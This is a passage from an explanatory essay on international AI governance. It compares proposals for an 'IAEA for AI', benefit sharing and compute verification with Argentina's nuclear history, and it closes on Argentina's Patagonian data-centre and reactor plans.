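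Governments and companies have since disagreed about who should run such a body. In July 2025 China became the first major power to propose one formally, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Kalak (2026) reports in *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit* that Altman repeated his call in New Delhi in February 2026. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that by May OpenAI was backing a body led by the United States, with China as a member. In July Chesterman and Hall (2026) objected in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states, and called for an international agency. Delegates met in Geneva that week for a UN dialogue on AI governance, which draws on the work of a panel of 40 experts, according to UN News (2026), though neither the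 dialogue nor the panel can carry out inspections.

### What the proposals offer in return

The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear technology, which gives countries without weapons a reason to belong. Writers on AI call the equivalent "benefit sharing". *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three forms. Leading countries could share the resources for building AI, such as chips and data, or access to finished systems, or the profits. They could make any of these conditional on safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise treats shared technology as an incentive for states not at the forefront of AI to join a treaty.

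Other proposals rely more on exclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify countries' compliance with common standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would keep advanced chips from countries outside the rules. It cites Article III of the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, and only members could own chips that might otherwise lead to superintelligence.

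A country that joined one of these stricter schemes would mainly avoid a loss. Restraint helped Argentina's nuclear trade in much the same way, by removing obstacles. But in AI most of the obstacles do not exist yet, so the leading countries would have to create them first. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to coerce weaker ones. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* compares it to foreign aid as a tool in US-Chinese rivalry, and warns that it could concentrate power further in those two countries.

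### Where the nuclear parallels come from

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", adapts Atoms for Peace, the American programme that helped Argentina start its research reactors. Under its proposal, member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits and jointly restrict outsiders' access to key supplies.

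Much of the history in these works concerns the great powers. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams Hatz reviewed, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. They expect rivals to reject AI proposals that do the same. Argentina long objected to the NPT on similar grounds.

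Outside the AI literature, Dunlap's *ABACC to the future* (2022) asks whether other nuclear rivals could copy the inspection system of Argentina and Brazil. The AI proposals draw on treaties and agencies, not on one country's experience of accepting limits late. Any lesson for a state giving up frontier AI is therefore an inference from Argentina's nuclear history and should not be attributed to these writers.

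### Four possible specialities

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes four strategies for middle powers. One is to specialise in one part of the AI supply chain. The others are to align with the United States or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

Model evaluation is the most developed speciality. Evaluators test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. In November 2023, Britain founded a government institute to do this testing, now called the AI Security Institute, which has tested models from leading American companies. CEBRI, a Brazilian foreign policy institute, counts eight such bodies created by February 2025 and proposes one for Brazil.

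Verification hardware would show where AI chips are and what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that could prove their location remotely. No country seems to specialise in this hardware yet. The nearest model is the Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. One drawback of that position is that the Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China, partly under American pressure, much as Argentina stopped INVAP's shipment to Iran.

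Inspectors of AI would visit data centres, count chips and check records. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools to see which might work for AI. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University in Sweden, proposes an organisation modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW. It would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and anomalies in the data could trigger an inspection automatically. The trigger would be automatic because governments have rarely dared to demand an inspection of a country with a powerful ally.

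Finland, for example, has a national speciality in inspection. Researchers at the University of Helsinki began developing methods to detect chemical weapons in 1973, twenty years before governments signed the treaty banning those weapons. Their institute, VERIFIN, is now one of the laboratories the OPCW trusts to analyse samples.

A country could also apply AI to one science or industry. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which 23 member states fund, put its own AI forecasting model into daily operation in February 2025. Training it took a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a frontier language model.

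### Can inspectors tell permitted work from forbidden work?

Argentina could go on selling research reactors partly because they are poor tools for making bombs. The scale of AI training offers a similar protection. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the research group Epoch AI. A testing centre with 100 of these chips would therefore need:

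2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (100 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 16 years

A 100-megawatt data centre could run about 70,000 such chips and would need about eight days. Inspectors could largely ignore small centres and concentrate on big ones, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a town.

But this protection weakens over time. A bomb will always need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, while researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, the same 100 chips could produce a model as good as GPT-4 in about 24 days. Such a model would be obsolete as a product by then, but its age would not remove any dangerous ability the treaty was meant to prevent.

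AI chips are also easier to repurpose than nuclear plants. The same chips can test a model one day and train another the next, and a government can rent chips abroad over the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade the rules. It suggests making a forbidden training run more than 100 times slower, which would stretch those eight days to over two years. A large data centre is therefore more like the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu than a research reactor, since its owner can use it for permitted or forbidden work and outsiders have to check which it is doing.

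### How much would the country give up?

Argentina gave up the option of building a weapon it could never have sold, and kept every civilian use of nuclear technology. In AI, the restricted technology is itself the valuable product. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) expects AI to transform human affairs at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Dennis and colleagues cite some economists who expect a modest effect on growth and others who think governments should plan for far-reaching automation within a decade. If that automation comes, the countries that own frontier models could gain far more money and power than Argentina could have gained from a bomb.

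But most countries have little chance of building frontier AI. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier states, with companies in Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates trying to reach the frontier. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for most uses, from factories to hospitals. A country that agreed to forgo frontier AI but could still use such models would give up only a small chance of building the best ones.

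That makes the comparison with Argentina reasonable for most middle-income countries, but less so for France, which has a serious developer in Mistral. It is also weaker for a group of countries that could build frontier models together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, is about such a group.

### Would the rules create customers?

Nuclear export rules helped INVAP by making it an acceptable seller, but they did not create its market. Hospitals and scientists wanted isotopes and neutrons anyway, and INVAP had few competitors mainly because research reactors are hard to build.

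An AI treaty could create demand for trusted testing more directly. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a developer in an uncertified country could lose access to certified markets, so its government would have a strong reason to pay for it. Members could also limit who does the testing. The OPCW, for example, already sends samples only to laboratories that it has approved and that keep passing its regular tests.

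No such treaty exists, and even under one, a testing centre would have few customers. Perhaps a dozen companies would need their largest models tested, most of them American or Chinese, and their governments might prefer to do the testing themselves. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with direct government oversight of AI laboratories while preparing international institutions for later. A testing centre in a third country could wait years for work under that arrangement.

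### Did the skill come first?

Argentina already had decades of nuclear experience when it accepted full inspection. That experience gave it something to sell afterwards and made other governments more interested in getting it to sign.

Some countries could enter AI negotiations with comparable skill. Britain can already test frontier models, and Canada has well-known researchers and companies. A country can also acquire inspection skills fairly quickly with help, as Argentina and Brazil did for ABACC.

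A country that has never trained a large model is in a weaker position. It resembles the United Arab Emirates, which had no enrichment plants when it renounced enrichment. The Emirates got nuclear cooperation with the United States and bought four power reactors from South Korea, but did not become a nuclear exporter.

If an AI treaty gives the best terms to countries that can already build frontier models, other countries have a reason to try to build them before they sign. Argentina kept its enrichment technology partly because it had mastered the process before the negotiations. A treaty that gave good terms to early signatories, whatever their skill, would avoid encouraging such a race, though it would require more from the leading countries.

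### Would the speciality keep its value?

Research reactors change slowly, so INVAP can still use OPAL to win customers.

AI advances much faster than reactor design. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis that found Chinese models have been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. If seven months separates the two leading countries, a testing centre that lost access to new models for a year could say little about the frontier. INVAP never had this problem, because it could design a good reactor without access to Siemens's latest one.

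Demand for testing may still grow as models improve, since more capable models can do more harm. An evaluator that sees every new generation also learns what to look for. Data-centre inspection should stay useful longer than evaluation, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity without knowing much about the model. Verification hardware falls somewhere between the two, because engineers would have to adapt it to each new generation of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says data-centre inspection could also start at once if countries let inspectors in.

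### A hypothetical offer

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a country has good engineers, an economy of $600 billion a year and no frontier AI laboratory. The members of a new AI treaty ask it not to train models above a set size and to open its large data centres to inspectors. In return they offer an accredited testing centre that would earn $100 million a year, assured access to the best models on sale, and a senior post in the treaty's agency.

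Inspectors could easily check the testing centre. For some years, a centre with 100 chips would be a bad place to train a frontier model. Inspectors would spend most of their time at the country's commercial data centres, where a secret training run would be more practical.

Whether the centre is adequate payment depends on the country's chances at the frontier. Suppose a successful frontier company would add 1% to the economy, or $6 billion a year. Ignoring the cost of trying, the centre would be worth as much as the attempt if the chance of success were:

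$100 million ÷ $6 billion ≈ 1 in 60

A country with a much better chance than this should want more than a testing centre. Most countries' chances are probably worse, and the attempt would cost billions of dollars, so for them the centre could be a fair exchange.

Access to AI models would matter far more than the centre. If good AI tools raised the country's output by half of one per cent, they would be worth $3 billion a year, 30 times the centre's income. But access is only a reward if the country would lose it by refusing to sign, and Dennis and colleagues point out that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The promise would become valuable mainly if treaty members began to cut off outsiders, and the country might then reasonably see the offer as a threat.

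Relying on such a promise is also risky, as Argentina found when its nuclear suppliers changed their terms after India's test. A careful government would ask for several suppliers of AI and for compensation if any of them withdrew. The IAEA offers some protection for nuclear fuel by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails. A reserve copy of an AI model would be less useful because, unlike stored uranium, it would go out of date.

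The testing centre would need guarantees too. Accreditation brings no income if developers can take their models elsewhere, so the country should ask for a fixed share of the work. Its engineers have never trained a frontier model and would have to spend time at companies that train them. They would also need to see new models before release, which the companies might resist for fear of losing secrets.

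The senior post is worth least, because its holder, like Grossi, could not take instructions from any government. The post might help the country's leaders defend the treaty at home, but the holder would eventually leave and another country's candidate would take over.

A country asked to forgo frontier AI should probably accept if it has little chance of building frontier models and would lose access by staying out. If it would keep its access, the centre and the post it is offered are poor compensation for a permanent limit. It might still sign if the treaty also restrained the countries it feared. Argentina had that reason to sign, because Brazil accepted the same inspections on the same day. A country without a frontier laboratory would get the same protection only if the United States and China accepted limits on their own models.

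### Argentina's own AI plans

Nobody has asked Argentina to give up frontier AI, and its government is trying to attract AI companies. In October 2026, Milei told the US Chamber of Commerce, "We are not going to regulate artificial intelligence" (ABC News, *Argentina's Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven*, 2026). His government is offering Patagonia, with its cold climate, strong winds and natural gas, as a site for companies whose data centres face growing opposition in the United States and Europe.

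Milei first linked AI to nuclear power in December 2024, when he appeared with Reidel and Grossi to announce a plan for small reactors. He argued that conventional energy could not meet AI's demand for electricity. World Nuclear News' *Argentina aims to be nuclear pioneer, President Milei says* reported that the IAEA then signed a memorandum with Argentina on using small reactors to power data centres. The plan's last phase was a "Nuclear City" in Patagonia, where reactors would power data centres for foreign technology companies, according to Rest of World's *Argentina Hopes To Attract Big Tech With Nuclear-Powered AI Data Centers* (2025).

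The reactors have advanced only as plans. In October 2026 NA-SA suspended the large power station that China was to finance at Atucha. Abel (2026) explains in *Nucleoeléctrica no construirá la 4ª central nuclear con China* that the company could not cancel the project outright because the two governments had arranged it through diplomatic channels. The suspension frees land for Meitner Energy's ACR-300. NA-SA is preparing a tender for a private reactor on the site, according to U-238's *Nucleoeléctrica frenó Atucha III con China y habilita el predio* (2026). Modern Power Systems reports in *First SMR deal in Argentina is nuclear investment landmark* that INVAP owns 40% of Meitner and the Ansari group owns 60%. INVAP could therefore profit from the reactor as a part-owner of Meitner as well as the reactor's designer.

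The data centres are not much further along. OpenAI and the Argentine company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for the largest, Stargate Argentina, in October 2025, as Buenos Aires Times' *OpenAI, Sur Energy to build massive AI data centre in Patagonia* (2025) reported. Its proposed cost of up to $25 billion is about 125 times what INVAP earned from OPAL. Jungco (2026), in *Tech Firms Plan Billion-Dollar AI Data Centers in Patagonia*, describes where the main projects stood in September:

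| Project | Power | Cost | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Argentina | Up to 500 MW | Up to $25 billion | No final contract with OpenAI by August |
| Pampa Energía, Neuquén | Up to 500 MW | Nearly $900 million for electrical works alone | Seeking investors; interested companies want to start with 20–40 MW |
| Green Capital, Chubut | Up to 300 MW | $3 billion | Seeking investors; no customer by November |
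| FlexDomes, Neuquén | 120 MW | $1.4 billion | Seeking investors |

Nuclear power plays little part in these projects. Stargate's first 100 megawatts are due in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports*, while an ACR-300 could hardly be ready before the early 2030s. Sur Energy plans to use renewable electricity, and Pampa Energía plans to burn gas. Together the four projects could need about 1,400 megawatts, almost as much as the 1,631 megawatts Argentina's three nuclear power stations can produce.

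Many of the developers are also waiting for tax incentives. The Buenos Aires Times reports that the lower house of Congress has passed the Super RIGI, a scheme covering industries that include AI and small and medium-sized reactors. It would cut corporate income tax from 25% to 15% for projects of at least $1 billion. The Senate had not voted on it by early November. Fundar (2026), an Argentine research group, notes a gap between the investments announced under the existing scheme and the money that has arrived. It accepts that Argentina's history of defaults and broken contracts makes guarantees necessary, but thinks the country's energy and climate give it room to bargain for more.

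Critics doubt that Argentina will gain much even if the data centres open. The proposed incentives do not oblige companies to reserve any computing capacity for local users. Perfil's *Argentinos* (2026) says Argentines would be caretakers of other people's AI, and asks how much of the $25 billion will stay in the country. The objection is fair, because INVAP sold reactors its own engineers had designed, while the host of a foreign data centre mainly sells electricity and land.

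Two bills in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, the lower house of Congress, propose other approaches, though neither is law. The *Ley de Inteligencia Artificial Productiva* would create national centres for applying AI to production and public services, which is close to the specialisation a country might accept in place of frontier AI. The *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Soberana* aims for national computing capacity and models developed in Argentina. It revives the ambition of CNEA's founders, who wanted to master nuclear technology rather than depend on others for it.

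If the data centres are built, Argentina would matter to any future AI treaty because it would host the chips. Inspectors would want to visit even Stargate's first phase, which would be large enough to train a model of GPT-4's size in about eight days. Argentina could bargain over inspectors' access, as it once did over its nuclear plants. But it built those plants itself, whereas the chips in Patagonia would belong to companies that could put their next data centre in another country.
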